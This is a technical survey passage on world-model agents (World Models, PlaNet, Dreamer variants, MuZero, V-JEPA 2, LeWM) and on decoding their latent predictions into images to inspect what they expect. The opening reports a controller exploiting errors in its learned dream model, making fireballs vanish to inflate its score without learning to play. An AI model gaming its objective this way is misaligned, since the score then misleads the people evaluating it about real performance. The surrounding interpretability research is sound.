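In early experiments, the controller learned to exploit errors in M's predictions. In some episodes it moved so that the dreamed monsters never fired, and when a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Someone who saw only its score in the dream would have thought it played well. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller had access to all of M's hidden state, which made it easy to find actions that led M into situations far from its training data, where its predictions were wrong.

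They made cheating harder by raising the *temperature*, $\tau$, which makes the dream noisier by drawing the next $z$ more randomly. At a low temperature, M's most likely predictions nearly always come up, and at a high one, the unlikely ones appear more often.

| Temperature in the dream | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
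| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.1, the samples never came from the part of M's distribution in which fireballs form. The monsters therefore never fired, whatever the controller did, and it didn't have to cheat to score well.

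Decoding an expectation from the most probable latent state removes sampling noise from the picture, but in this game it would probably also have removed the fireballs, which the player most needs to expect.

### What the image loss leaves in the latent state

V learned to reproduce frames before the other two networks were trained, so its training did not depend on the task. Ha and Schmidhuber found that it reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls but not the tiles on the racing track, which the car has to visit to earn its reward. Its reconstructions also did not always show the right number of monsters.

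PlaNet and the Dreamer agents train the encoder, memory, dynamics predictor and decoder together. When a decoded pixel is wrong, training adjusts both the decoder and the networks that produced $z_t$ and $h_t$, so the latent state becomes a code suited to that decoder. The loss directly rewards accurate reconstruction of the current frame, so an accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence about the rest of the agent. The image decoded from the prior is more informative because no term in the loss compares it with the camera frame.

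That comparison is possible because PlaNet passes all information about the observation through the random draw of $z_t$. Hafner and colleagues do this to prevent a deterministic shortcut from the input to the reconstruction. If the current image could also enter $h_t$ directly, the "expected" picture would be based partly on the frame it is supposed to predict.

Training the decoder with the agent does not make it prioritise the parts of the image that matter for the task. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that large, irrelevant areas such as the background dominate the pixel loss. For example, in a 64 × 64 greyscale image with brightness between 0 and 1, omitting a four-pixel target adds at most 4 to the total squared error. An average squared error of 0.001 on the other 4,092 pixels adds 4.1, although it corresponds to a brightness error of only about 3%, which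 few viewers would notice. A model with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss as much by slightly improving the background as by drawing the target.

When a small object is missing from the image decoded after an observation, the model may not have stored it because omitting it added little to the loss. The decoder can also draw a background in detail even if the agent has no use for it.

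### Rollouts from PlaNet to DreamerV3

PlaNet's best-known pictures are open-loop rollouts that start from five reconstructed context frames. Hafner and colleagues describe the predictions for a simulated running cheetah as pixel-accurate for 50 steps, well beyond the 12 steps that PlaNet plans ahead. The DreamerV3 maze demonstration has nearly the same format, with 45 predicted frames.

Both demonstrations replay a recorded sequence of actions. By contrast, in the first Dreamer agent, presented in *Dream to Control* (2019), imagined sequences start from latent states of real past experience, and the policy then picks the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited its model through the actions it chose, and a rollout with recorded actions could easily have failed to show that. Looking for such exploits requires decoding rollouts in which the current policy acts.

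Drift is easier to see in a world with many objects. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (Jain, Sujit and colleagues, 2022) introduces BringBackShapes, an environment where an agent sees only the part of an arena around it and has to push objects into a goal area while avoiding distractors. In the paper's rollouts, DreamerV2 changed the colour and shape of objects, while a model with a modified memory kept both the same.

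The modification concerns how the memory changes from step to step. An ordinary recurrent memory blends old and new values every time. If the blend keeps 95% of the old value at each step, only about 10% of it is left after 45 steps. Jain and colleagues replaced the blend with an all-or-nothing choice for each entry of the memory:

$$h_t = u_t \odot \tilde h_t + (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1}, \qquad u_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

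Here $\tilde h_t$ is the proposed new memory, $u_t$ is a vector of randomly drawn gates, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A memory entry stays unchanged when its gate is 0, so the model can keep information about an object that has left the view.

In such an environment, an object's colour and shape are a better test of a rollout than its position. Chance affects what happens, so a rollout that puts an object in the wrong place may still have been a reasonable prediction. Objects never change colour, though, so a rollout in which one does is always wrong. The gated model also scored higher than DreamerV2 in most versions of BringBackShapes, over five training runs each. This is consistent with the decoded images, but it doesn't show that the fading colours caused DreamerV2's lower scores.

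How convincing these images are depends on which sequences a paper prints and on how people judge them. Hafner and colleagues picked PlaNet's sequences at random from test episodes, which guards against showing only the best ones. But the agent collected those episodes alongside its training data, so they mostly contain familiar situations. "Pixel-accurate" is also a judgement by eye, without an error bar. A viewer will notice an object that turns from red to blue but probably not a leg that moves 5% too slowly, even if the leg's speed matters more for control. Hafner and colleagues also trained probes for positions and velocities, which help with this problem because a reader can check their open-loop predictions against the simulator's true values.

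### Three rows for each time step

A long rollout shows how errors build up, but it doesn't show how each new observation changes the belief. For that, one needs three images for every time step: the true frame, the image decoded from the prior and the image decoded from the posterior. Anyone with access to a trained RSSM agent can produce them while it acts:

```
h, z, a = initial_state()              # before the first observation
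for t in range(T):
    o = preprocess(camera())           # exactly what the encoder receives
    h = memory(h, z, a)                # contains nothing from o
    prior = dynamics_predictor(h)
    posterior = encoder(h, o)

    before = decoder(h, prior.mode())
    after  = decoder(h, posterior.mode())
    others = [decoder(h, prior.sample()) for k in range(20)]

    save(t, o, before, after, after - before, others,
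         KL(posterior, prior))

    z = posterior.sample()             # the agent continues as usual
    a = policy(h, z)
    act(a)
```

The agent's networks stay frozen. The rows use the most probable latent states so that random sampling doesn't affect the difference image. The 20 extra samples are included because, as in the Doom result, a likely but uneventful prediction can hide a less likely but dangerous one. An event with a 5% probability will still be missing from all 20 samples about 36% of the time.

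The true frame used for comparison should be the image the encoder received. PlaNet shrinks its images to 64 × 64 pixels and reduces each colour channel to 5 bits, or 32 levels. Comparing its output with the original camera picture would count missing details as errors, even though the model never received them.

The difference image should keep its sign, for example with grey for no change, lighter pixels where the observation added brightness and darker ones where it removed some. It is part of a simple identity:

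$$\underbrace{o_t - \text{before}}_{\text{prediction error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(\text{after} - \text{before})}_{\text{corrected by the observation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(o_t - \text{after})}_{\text{still missing afterwards}}$$

If a door opens unexpectedly and the model updates its latent state to include it, the door appears in the first term on the right. A scratch on the wall that the latent state never stores appears only in the second term, in every frame. Subtracting the prior image from the camera frame would mix the two terms and make the agent look surprised by the scratch each time. The saved KL value also includes changes that the decoder cannot draw.

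Deciding in advance which frames to print, such as every tenth frame of a held-out episode, avoids picking flattering examples. The frames with the largest KL values are also worth printing, labelled as such, because the observation changed the belief most there.

Published figures rarely contain this comparison. PlaNet's rollout figure has posterior images for the context frames and prior images for the later ones, but never both for the same frame. Only the first predicted frame of each sequence is a one-step expectation. Ha and Schmidhuber show reconstructions and dreams but don't pair them either. Benfeghoul and colleagues decoded one-step priors, but used the images as encoder input to estimate future information gain. These few papers are not a survey, but the gap has a plausible explanation. Researchers can use reconstructions to check whether the training loss is working and long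 rollouts to check whether the model is good enough for planning, while the one-step expectation mainly interests people who want to understand the agent.

### Dreamer agents without an image decoder

DreamerV3, whose journal version appeared in 2025, still learns by reconstructing its observations, and researchers in 2026 still use it as the standard for comparison. But some newer agents based on it have no image decoder.

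Simply deleting the decoder doesn't work well. In the R2-Dreamer experiments, a Dreamer without one performed poorly, because the remaining losses contained no explicit objective for learning from images. Morihira and colleagues therefore replaced the reconstruction loss with one that compares vectors. A linear layer projects the latent state to a vector $k_t$ of the same size as the encoder's output $e_t$, and training minimises

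$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between entry $i$ of $k_t$ and entry $j$ of $e_t$ across a batch of training data. The first sum is small when each entry of the projected state rises and falls with the matching entry of the encoded image. The second discourages different entries from carrying the same information. A latent state that ignored the image would have correlations near zero, so the first sum would stay large.

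R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and on 50 robot-arm tasks. It trained for one million steps on a walking task in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for the same team's version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the original code. Its clearest advantage was on five tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects to a few pixels, for example a ball to one-twelfth of its normal size, and there it did substantially better than DreamerV3. They designed these tasks to penalise methods that overlook small objects, so the result supports their argument about pixel loss but is weaker evidence about ordinary scenes.

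Without a decoder to inspect, Morihira and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured how much the policy's output changed. The sensitive region was concentrated around the target for R2-Dreamer and more spread out for the other agents. Such a map shows which pixels affect the next action, but not what the agent expects to see.

Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) introduced NE-Dreamer in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*. NE-Dreamer uses the same kind of loss, but a transformer first predicts the encoding of the *next* image from the history of latent states and actions, and the loss compares this prediction with the actual encoding. They tested it on four tasks in which an agent has to navigate rooms and remember what it saw. With equally large models and 50 million steps of experience, NE-Dreamer clearly outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. Nearly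 all of the gain disappeared when they trained it to match the current encoding instead of the next one. On standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer only matched the other agents.

Bredis and colleagues trained a post-hoc decoder for each agent. In the images decoded from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, an important object could be present at one time step and fade at the next, although the scene hadn't changed. In the images from NE-Dreamer, the object stayed. The fading is surprising for Dreamer, whose training loss penalizes errors in every reconstructed frame, but it is consistent with small objects contributing little to that loss. This evidence is limited because it consists of selected frames, on which the researchers circled the relevant objects. They also leave open whether NE-Dreamer can match reconstruction in tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

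A broader comparison is less favourable to the agents without decoders. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore without task reward, under 24 exploration objectives, and then tested how well the resulting world models supported new tasks. DreamerV3 generally outperformed NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, including in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents played from images. But the models without reconstruction did better in Craftax when the agents explored by learning distinguishable skills, and R2-Dreamer did well at transferring between walking tasks when it received joint positions instead of camera images. Keller and colleagues caution that the three agents also differ in their auxiliary predictors and loss weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

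The two sets of results may be compatible. In the experiments by Bredis and colleagues, the task reward helped train the world model from the start. In those by Keller and colleagues, it didn't influence the model during exploration. An agent that doesn't yet know its task may benefit from storing details that seem useless at the time. Neither paper tests this explanation.

R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer both keep the RSSM's prior and posterior, so the size of each belief update can still be measured even though neither produces images. Training a new decoder for NE-Dreamer is more complicated because the agent makes two predictions about the next step. The transformer's predicted encoding is used only as a training signal. Imagined rollouts use the RSSM's prior, so that is the prediction to decode.

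## Decoders attached to agents that predict without images

MuZero predicts rewards, values and policies, and a JEPA agent predicts the encoding of the next observation. Neither needs to produce an image, so anyone who wants to see their predictions as images has to add a decoder. The meaning of those images depends on how the decoder was trained.

### Attaching a decoder to a finished agent

Suppose the agent's encoder $E$ computes a latent state $z_t = E(o_t)$ and its predictor $P$ computes the next one, $\hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$. Attaching a decoder $D$ takes five steps.

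1. Freeze the agent. This means fixing its weights and also switching off any behaviour specific to training. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, for example, present a JEPA that uses batch normalisation and dropout. In training mode, batch normalisation makes the code for one frame depend on the other frames in the batch, and dropout disables a random tenth of the predictor's units.
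2. Collect pairs of latent states and images by running the agent or replaying its recorded episodes. Keep some whole episodes for testing. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would make the decoder look better than it is.
3. Choose whether the decoder will learn from encoder outputs or predictor outputs.
4. Train the decoder to reproduce the images, and block its gradients from reaching the agent.
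5. Decode predictions. Before $o_{t+1}$ arrives, compute $\hat z_{t+1}$ and save $D(\hat z_{t+1})$. Afterwards, save $D(z_{t+1})$ and the true frame next to it.

With squared error, the two options in step 3 are

$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|o_t - D(\mathrm{sg}(z_t))\big\|^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_D\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|o_{t+1} - D(\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_{t+1}))\big\|^2$$

The first decoder draws the scene that a state normally stands for, so it can show the agent's mistakes, but only if the predictor represents scenes the same way as the encoder. The second draws the average of the scenes that followed when the agent predicted that state. This average can hide mistakes, as in the earlier example of the ball behind two doors.

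The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the decoder's errors from changing the agent. If a developer instead trains the decoder together with the agent and lets gradients through, the encoder's weights $\theta$ follow

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}}$$

The second term trains the encoder to keep whatever the decoder needs to draw the frame. Suppose a MuZero agent plays in a room with a clock, and the time never affects the reward. Of the two losses, only the decoder's trains the encoder to store the time. Images from a jointly trained decoder might then show the correct time, but this would not show that MuZero normally stores it.

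A post-hoc decoder avoids this problem, but its failures are harder to interpret. If its images show a clock without hands, the agent may have discarded the time from its representation, or the decoder may have been too small or trained too briefly to recover it.

An intermediate option is to train the decoder alongside the agent but block its gradients from reaching the agent. The agent then learns as it would have without a decoder. However, the agent's code keeps changing while it learns, so the decoder should continue training for a while after the agent has finished.

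### Where MuZero's predictions end up

MuZero has three networks. A representation network $h$ encodes recent observations as a latent state, a dynamics network $g$ predicts the next latent state and the reward after an action, and a prediction network $f$ computes a policy and a value from a latent state. To choose a move, MuZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which starts from $h(o_t)$, uses $g$ to add one predicted state at a time to a tree of possible futures, and favours moves whose branches have a high average value.

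When the next observation arrives, MuZero encodes it and starts a new search tree from that encoding, which replaces the old prediction instead of being combined with it. One can still decode the states from before and after the observation, but the difference between them isn't a belief update like an RSSM's.

MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and policies several steps ahead. Its standard loss doesn't compare a predicted latent state with the encoding of what actually happened. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects the latent space, using small control tasks in which the agent receives physical quantities instead of images. In one task, MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and its position and velocity fully describe the state.

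De Vries and colleagues trained an agent on MountainCar with only four numbers in its latent state, and projected these onto three dimensions for plotting. The agent had recovered much of the true space of positions and velocities, although it had learned only from rewards and targets derived from them. But it had bent and stretched that space, so that situations the car could easily move between were close together, while two with similar positions and velocities could be far apart if the car needed a long detour to get from one to the other. They note that situations the car can easily move between also have similar values, because MountainCar has only one starting region and one goal. The plots therefore don't show whether the agent had organised its latent space by reachability or just by value.

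Next, they plotted one successful episode as two paths in the latent space. For the first, they encoded every true observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and let $g$ predict the rest from the recorded actions. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one went through a completely different region. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

A decoder trained on encoder outputs would have had no examples from that region, so its images of the predictions could be nonsense even if the predictions were good. In another test, de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the true state only every several steps, so they had to act on predicted states in between. All versions, including the standard one, still solved MountainCar when they saw the true state every tenth step. This suggests that MuZero can encode the same situation in two ways, both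 of which $f$ can use. In that case, a decoder trained on predictor outputs may be the only one that can decode the predictions, even though it tends to hide the agent's mistakes.

De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to bring the paths together. One penalises the distance between the predicted state and the encoding of the true one:

$$\sum_k \big\| \mathrm{sg}(h(o_{t+k})) - \hat z_{t+k} \big\|^2$$

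The stop-gradient has a different purpose here. It makes the predictions move toward the encodings but not the reverse, because if both moved, they could converge on a trivial code that is the same for every situation. The other loss adds a decoder and penalises errors in the decoded predictions. Both losses brought the paths closer together, the first more than the second. Both also sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, though all versions eventually performed equally well. Neither loss helped in a pole-balancing task with frequent rewards.

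### Decoded images from MuZero's search

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used both kinds of loss to look at MuZero's predictions in five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 × 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They trained a decoder together with each agent, on the encoded state and on predictions up to five steps ahead, and let its gradients into the agent. For the Atari games, they also added a *state-consistency loss*, which aligns predicted states with encoded ones. The full loss is

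$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell_d\big(o_{t+k},\, D(\hat z_{t+k})\big) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} \ell_c\big(z_{t+k},\, \hat z_{t+k}\big)$$

where $\hat z_t = z_t$ when $k = 0$. The decoder weight $\lambda_d$ was 1 for the board games and 25 for the Atari games.

To check whether the decoder affected playing strength, they trained a second agent for each game with $\lambda_d = 0$.

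| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go (Elo rating) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder makes no significant difference overall, in line with earlier work by Hamrick and colleagues. The apparent exception in Go, a lead of 89 Elo points that corresponds to winning about 62.5% of games, could easily come from chance variation between training runs. When Guei and colleagues trained Go agents with other weights for the two extra losses, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 without any clear trend.

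Agents can play similarly well even if the decoder changed their latent states. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong for $\lambda_d$ of 15 or less and much better for 25 or more. Adding the state-consistency loss made them clearer still. Yet all eight Breakout agents in this comparison scored between 331 and 384, again without a clear trend.

For current observations from late in training, the decoder drew the stones in the board games accurately and got most outlines right in the Atari games. But it left out the ball in Breakout, where the player scores by bouncing a ball off a paddle into a wall of bricks. The agent averaged 359 points, which would be very hard without any information about the ball. The latent state therefore probably contained that information, and the decoder failed to draw it because a ball of a few pixels adds little to the loss. The images were worse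 for positions from early in training, which the finished agents no longer encountered. Stones appeared in the wrong places, and bricks, ghosts and balls were blurry or missing.

Guei and colleagues then had the dynamics network predict 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. In the board games, the decoded boards were good after a few steps and blurry after 20. When the network predicted whole games from the opening position, the decoded boards contained several mistakes but roughly followed the real game. In the Atari games, the decoded images roughly followed the real game when the network predicted five steps ahead, but not when it predicted from the start of an episode. The paddle, the ghosts and the ball blurred or ended up in the wrong place.

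They attribute the difference to the greater visual complexity of Atari images. Another likely reason is that the recorded actions in a board game include both players' moves and so determine every future position, whereas in Ms. Pac-Man they determine only what the player does, and the model has to predict the ghosts. The five-step limit in training probably matters too. Neither the dynamics network nor the decoder was trained beyond five steps, so a blurry image after that point could come from either. However, the predicted values and policies, which don't depend on the decoder, also tended to get worse with depth.

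To find out how MuZero can play so well if its predictions go wrong, Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. The decoded images were clear for legal positions but blurry for impossible ones, which were in the tree because MuZero doesn't check the rules inside its search. In some of the impossible positions, a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and in others, play had continued after the game was over.

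In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. In a wider test, the dynamics network continued each of 500 games for 100 steps past the end. The values remained accurate for about the first ten steps. A latent state can therefore encode the correct result even if the board decoded from it is unreadable.

Averaging gives MuZero further protection. If the search evaluates a move $n$ times and each evaluation is the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\delta_i$, the average is

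$$\bar v = \mu + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. With nine independent errors of typical size 0.3, the average is off by only about 0.1. In Go, the averaged values were much more accurate than single ones. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to go in the same direction, but they stayed within a narrow range. An error that is the same for every move does little harm, since the search only has to find the best move.

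Guei and colleagues describe this as planning that corrects the model's inaccuracies, but the incorrect states remain in the tree, and averaging only reduces their influence on the choice of move. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but averaging did not prevent performance from falling in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once the search reached thousands of simulations.

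MuZero's choice of move depends on an average over many nodes, so a decoded image of one node can't show why it preferred that move. A blurry or impossible image is therefore only weak evidence of a bad decision.

### Decoded rollouts from a robot's world model

V-JEPA 2 is a video model developed at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor for robot actions, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a dataset of robot-arm recordings. To plan, the robot tries out actions in the predictor and looks for those whose predicted encoding is closest to that of a goal image. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved objects this way, although the training data included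 no recordings from either laboratory.

Planning doesn't require a decoder, but Assran and colleagues trained one afterwards to visualize the predictions. They chose the first option from step 3, so the decoder learned only from encoder outputs. They passed four-frame clips from DROID through the frozen encoder and trained the decoder to reconstruct each frame separately at 256 × 256 pixels. They used a squared-error loss and trained for 150,000 steps with batches of 1,024 frames. They then applied the decoder unchanged to the predictor's outputs.

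They kept this decoder simple to make it a better tool for interpretation. It doesn't sample randomly, so unlike a diffusion decoder, it can't draw a different plausible detail each time. Because it decodes one frame at a time, it also can't make a jerky prediction look smooth by filling in motion between frames, as the diffusion decoder in *RoboJEPA* could.

Their main illustration has three rows. The top row shows camera frames recorded as a robot in their laboratory moved a cup. The middle row shows the same frames after encoding and decoding. For the bottom row, the predictor received only the first frame and the robot's true actions, and the decoder turned the resulting predictions into images. The background is blurry even in the middle row, which doesn't use the predictor, so the predictor isn't the cause. Assran and colleagues attribute the blur partly to the decoder's limited capacity.

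In the bottom row, the arm moves correctly while the shelf and the background stay in place. The cup moves with the arm, but in the last frame it is slightly lower than in reality. Assran and colleagues interpret this as prediction errors building up.

Assran and colleagues also compared two rollouts with the same arm movements, one with the gripper closed and the other with it open. The decoded cup moves with the arm when the gripper is closed and stays where it was when the gripper is open. They say this suggests "a reasonable understanding of intuitive physics", including that objects persist and need support.

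This comparison is more informative than a single good-looking rollout because only the gripper setting differs. The predictor must use that setting, or the two rollouts would be identical. But the decoder could still be adding part of what we see. In DROID, a closed gripper in mid-air probably often holds something. If the predicted encoding contained only a closed gripper and a vague trace of a cup, the decoder might have learned to put the cup in the gripper. One could test this by starting from a scene without a cup and checking whether one appears when the gripper closes, or by training a probe for the cup's position and checking whether it agrees with the decoded image. The published comparison is a single example without measurements, so it suggests what the model can predict but doesn't show how often the model gets this right.

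Another experiment by Assran and colleagues found a fault in the predictor that would be hard to notice in decoded images. They moved the robot randomly and used the predictor to infer which action best explained the change from each frame to the next. The inferred directions were rotated relative to the true ones, by an angle that depended almost linearly on the camera's position. Images decoded from the predictions would still show an arm moving normally, but in a slightly wrong direction.

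In these experiments, the robot's planner planned only one step ahead, so, as with DreamerV3, a longer decoded rollout is a forecast that played no part in choosing the action. Decoding the one-step prediction for the chosen action and comparing it with the goal image would show what the planner relied on.

### Compact codes, pretrained codes and decoded goals

V-JEPA 2-AC inherits its encoder from a much larger training run. The JEPA by Maes and colleagues, LeWorldModel or LeWM, learns both encoder and predictor from the pixels of the task itself. It has 15 million parameters and summarises each frame in 192 numbers. Its loss has two terms:

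$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The loss has no stop-gradient, so its first term moves the prediction and the encoding toward each other. Unlike MuZero's loss, this gives them a shared code, which makes it more likely that a decoder trained on encodings can also decode predictions. The second term prevents the encoder from giving every frame the same code, which would make prediction trivially perfect. It projects a batch of latent states, $Z$, onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the projected values along each direction don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

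That Gaussian describes how latent states are spread over the training data and isn't a belief about any particular scene. LeWM predicts a single vector for a given state and action, so an image decoded from that vector can show several possible outcomes only as a blend.

How much a decoder can recover from 192 numbers depends on the scene. The near-perfect reconstructions of two rooms and the poor ones of block-pushing in *LePlanner* both came from a latent space of this size. DINO-WM, another JEPA-style world model, uses a frozen pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and stores a separate vector for each image patch. According to Maes and colleagues, this gives it about 200 times as many vectors per frame as LeWM. The layout of the patch vectors indicates where things are, whereas LeWM encodes all positions in one vector.

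A frozen, pretrained encoder also helps inspection because several agents can share it. One decoder trained on its outputs can then turn all of their predictions into images, so differences between the images are less likely to come from the decoder.

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) decoded LeWM's latent states in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, which compares LeWM with other planners, including DINO-WM. In their two-room task, LeWM reached a goal 35 steps away in 20% of attempts and never reached one 75 or more steps away. The planner planned only ten steps ahead, so none of the futures it evaluated came close to a distant goal. Even perfect images of the latent states could not have explained these failures.

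Their own agent, LAGO, adds intermediate goals. Given an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon", it predicts five latent states on the way to completing it, then plans actions that bring it close to those states. The same network produces both these subgoals and the agent's action-based predictions, as vectors in the same latent space. Someone who decodes one of these vectors without knowing which kind it is can easily misread it. For example, an image of the player next to the dragon could show what the agent expects to happen after its next few actions or what it is trying to achieve.

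Decoded subgoals could help with oversight, because a person could check before the agent moved whether it had understood the instruction. They might also help with debugging. In a grid world with deadly water, LAGO succeeded in 39% of attempts at a distance of 14 steps, and in 76% when Barbeau and colleagues replaced its subgoals with correct ones. Poor subgoals therefore caused many of the failures, and decoding them could show what was wrong.

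### Symbols instead of images

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, objects to attaching trained decoders at all, because they can supply details of their own. Liu therefore translated V-JEPA 2's encodings into a small set of symbols. The method learns eight reference vectors, $e_1, \dots, e_8$, from the frozen encoder's outputs, and replaces each latent vector with the number of the nearest one:

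$$s = \arg\min_k \|z - e_k\|$$

The symbols have no preset meanings, and the method does not use information about which video each vector came from. Liu compared pairs of action categories chosen to differ in hand grip, object shape, or how the movement unfolds. In all three comparisons, the two categories produced significantly different mixes of symbols.

The differences were small. The symbol and the category shared between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information. Liu expresses this as 1.2% to 3.9% of the three bits that eight symbols can carry, but with two equally common categories there is only one bit to learn, so the symbol supplied about 4% to 12% of it. Someone who saw a single symbol could guess the right category at most 61% of the time at the low end of that range and 70% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance.

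Liu argues that different actions look similar in this code because V-JEPA 2 has learned the physical structure they share. But the similarity could also come from the method, which used only five of its eight symbols and discarded everything else about each vector. The small differences that remain must come from the encoder, because the method had no access to the categories, but they could reflect the videos' scenery rather than their physics. Liu acknowledges that the categories are only proxies and leaves direct manipulation of physical properties to later work.

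The symbols thus solve the problem of decoders that invent details, but they lose much of the real detail. Five symbols can't show, for example, that a cup is slightly too low. Liu also applied them only to encodings of real videos, so they don't yet show what V-JEPA 2 predicts. The objection to decoders is also weaker when one can compare their images with what actually happened in many new episodes.

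### Looking for planned positions inside a chess network

All the decoders described so far read states that the agent explicitly computes as predictions. A network might also plan internally, by representing future positions in its intermediate layers while choosing a move. Decoding those layers might then reveal those positions.

An informal experiment tested this idea first on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The experimenters trained a recurrent network to count the live cells after two to four steps, and a decoder to reconstruct only the starting grid. When they applied the decoder to the network's later states, it often reconstructed the intermediate grids, even though the network was never required to output them. The average correlation with the true grids was between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the set-up.

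The conditions were favourable for decoding. The experimenters had trained the network on the additional task of counting the cells in the starting grid, which encouraged it to use the same code at the beginning and the end. They also trained the decoder with an extra loss that rewards realistic grids. Without that loss, many decoded cells were somewhere between alive and dead.

They then tried a pretrained AlphaZero chess network without changing its weights. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board using an early layer, and the board after the network's chosen move using the last shared layer. When applied to the layers in between, the decoder mostly drew the current board with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. It drew legal queen moves from some layers, but not consistently. The loss meant to make the boards realistic didn't noticeably help.

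The experimenters favor the explanation that networks plan in more abstract terms than they use for their input. A chess network might represent an attack on the king's side without representing where every piece would stand, just as a person planning to drive to work doesn't picture every turn. They acknowledge that the network may not have been searching at all, or that their method may have missed the search. In AlphaZero, the network has little need to search internally, because a separate tree search already looks ahead using the actual rules of chess.

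This difficulty doesn't arise with MuZero's tree search, because the program stores each predicted state separately, with the move that led to it. Experimenters therefore only have to decode what each state represents, whereas with the chess network they would first have had to establish that any of the layers represented a future position.

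## Experiments that watch a belief change as evidence arrives

In a simulator, an experimenter can check a decoded belief frame by frame. The program that draws the agent's images also stores the true position of the agent and every object, so the experimenter can compare the decoded belief with what was there and with what the agent had seen so far.

As an agent observes, a blur in its decoded picture may sharpen, or one of several possibilities may disappear. The picture may still show an object in place while it is out of sight, or a confident error long after the first contrary evidence. Sometimes the picture doesn't change even though the latent state behind it has. The evidence for some of these patterns is much better than for others.

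### A probe that outputs probabilities

The method comes from two DeepMind papers. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that researchers mostly judged an agent's representations by how well the agent performed. A high score doesn't show whether the representation contains a belief, so Guo and colleagues decoded the representation directly.

Their model has a recurrent network that takes in encoded frames and actions and produces a vector $b_t$, which is meant to serve as the belief state. They trained it without labels in three ways. The simplest was to predict the next frame. The other two were versions of *contrastive predictive coding* (CPC), in which a classifier $f$ has to distinguish the frame that really came $k$ steps later from one picked at random. In the version that also uses the agent's actions, a second network $g$ first carries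 $b_t$ forward through those actions, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln f\big(g(b_t, a_{t:t+k-1}),\, e_{t+k}\big) - \ln\Big(1 - f\big(g(b_t, a_{t:t+k-1}),\, e^{-}\big)\Big)$$

where $e_{t+k}$ is the encoding of the true later frame and $e^-$ that of the random one.

Guo and colleagues then trained a probe to read the agent's position and orientation from $b_t$, and blocked its gradients so that it couldn't change $b_t$. The probe is a classifier that assigns a probability $q(s \mid b)$ to each possible position and orientation $s$. Its expected loss splits much as the squared error of an image decoder does:

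$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(s \mid b)\big] = H(s \mid b) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P(s \mid b)\,\|\,q(s \mid b)\big]$$

The probe can't affect the first term, which is the uncertainty about $s$ that remains given $b$. The second term is zero only when the probe outputs the true frequencies $P(s \mid b)$, so the probe gives each possibility its own probability instead of blending them into one image.

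### Uncertainty that shrinks

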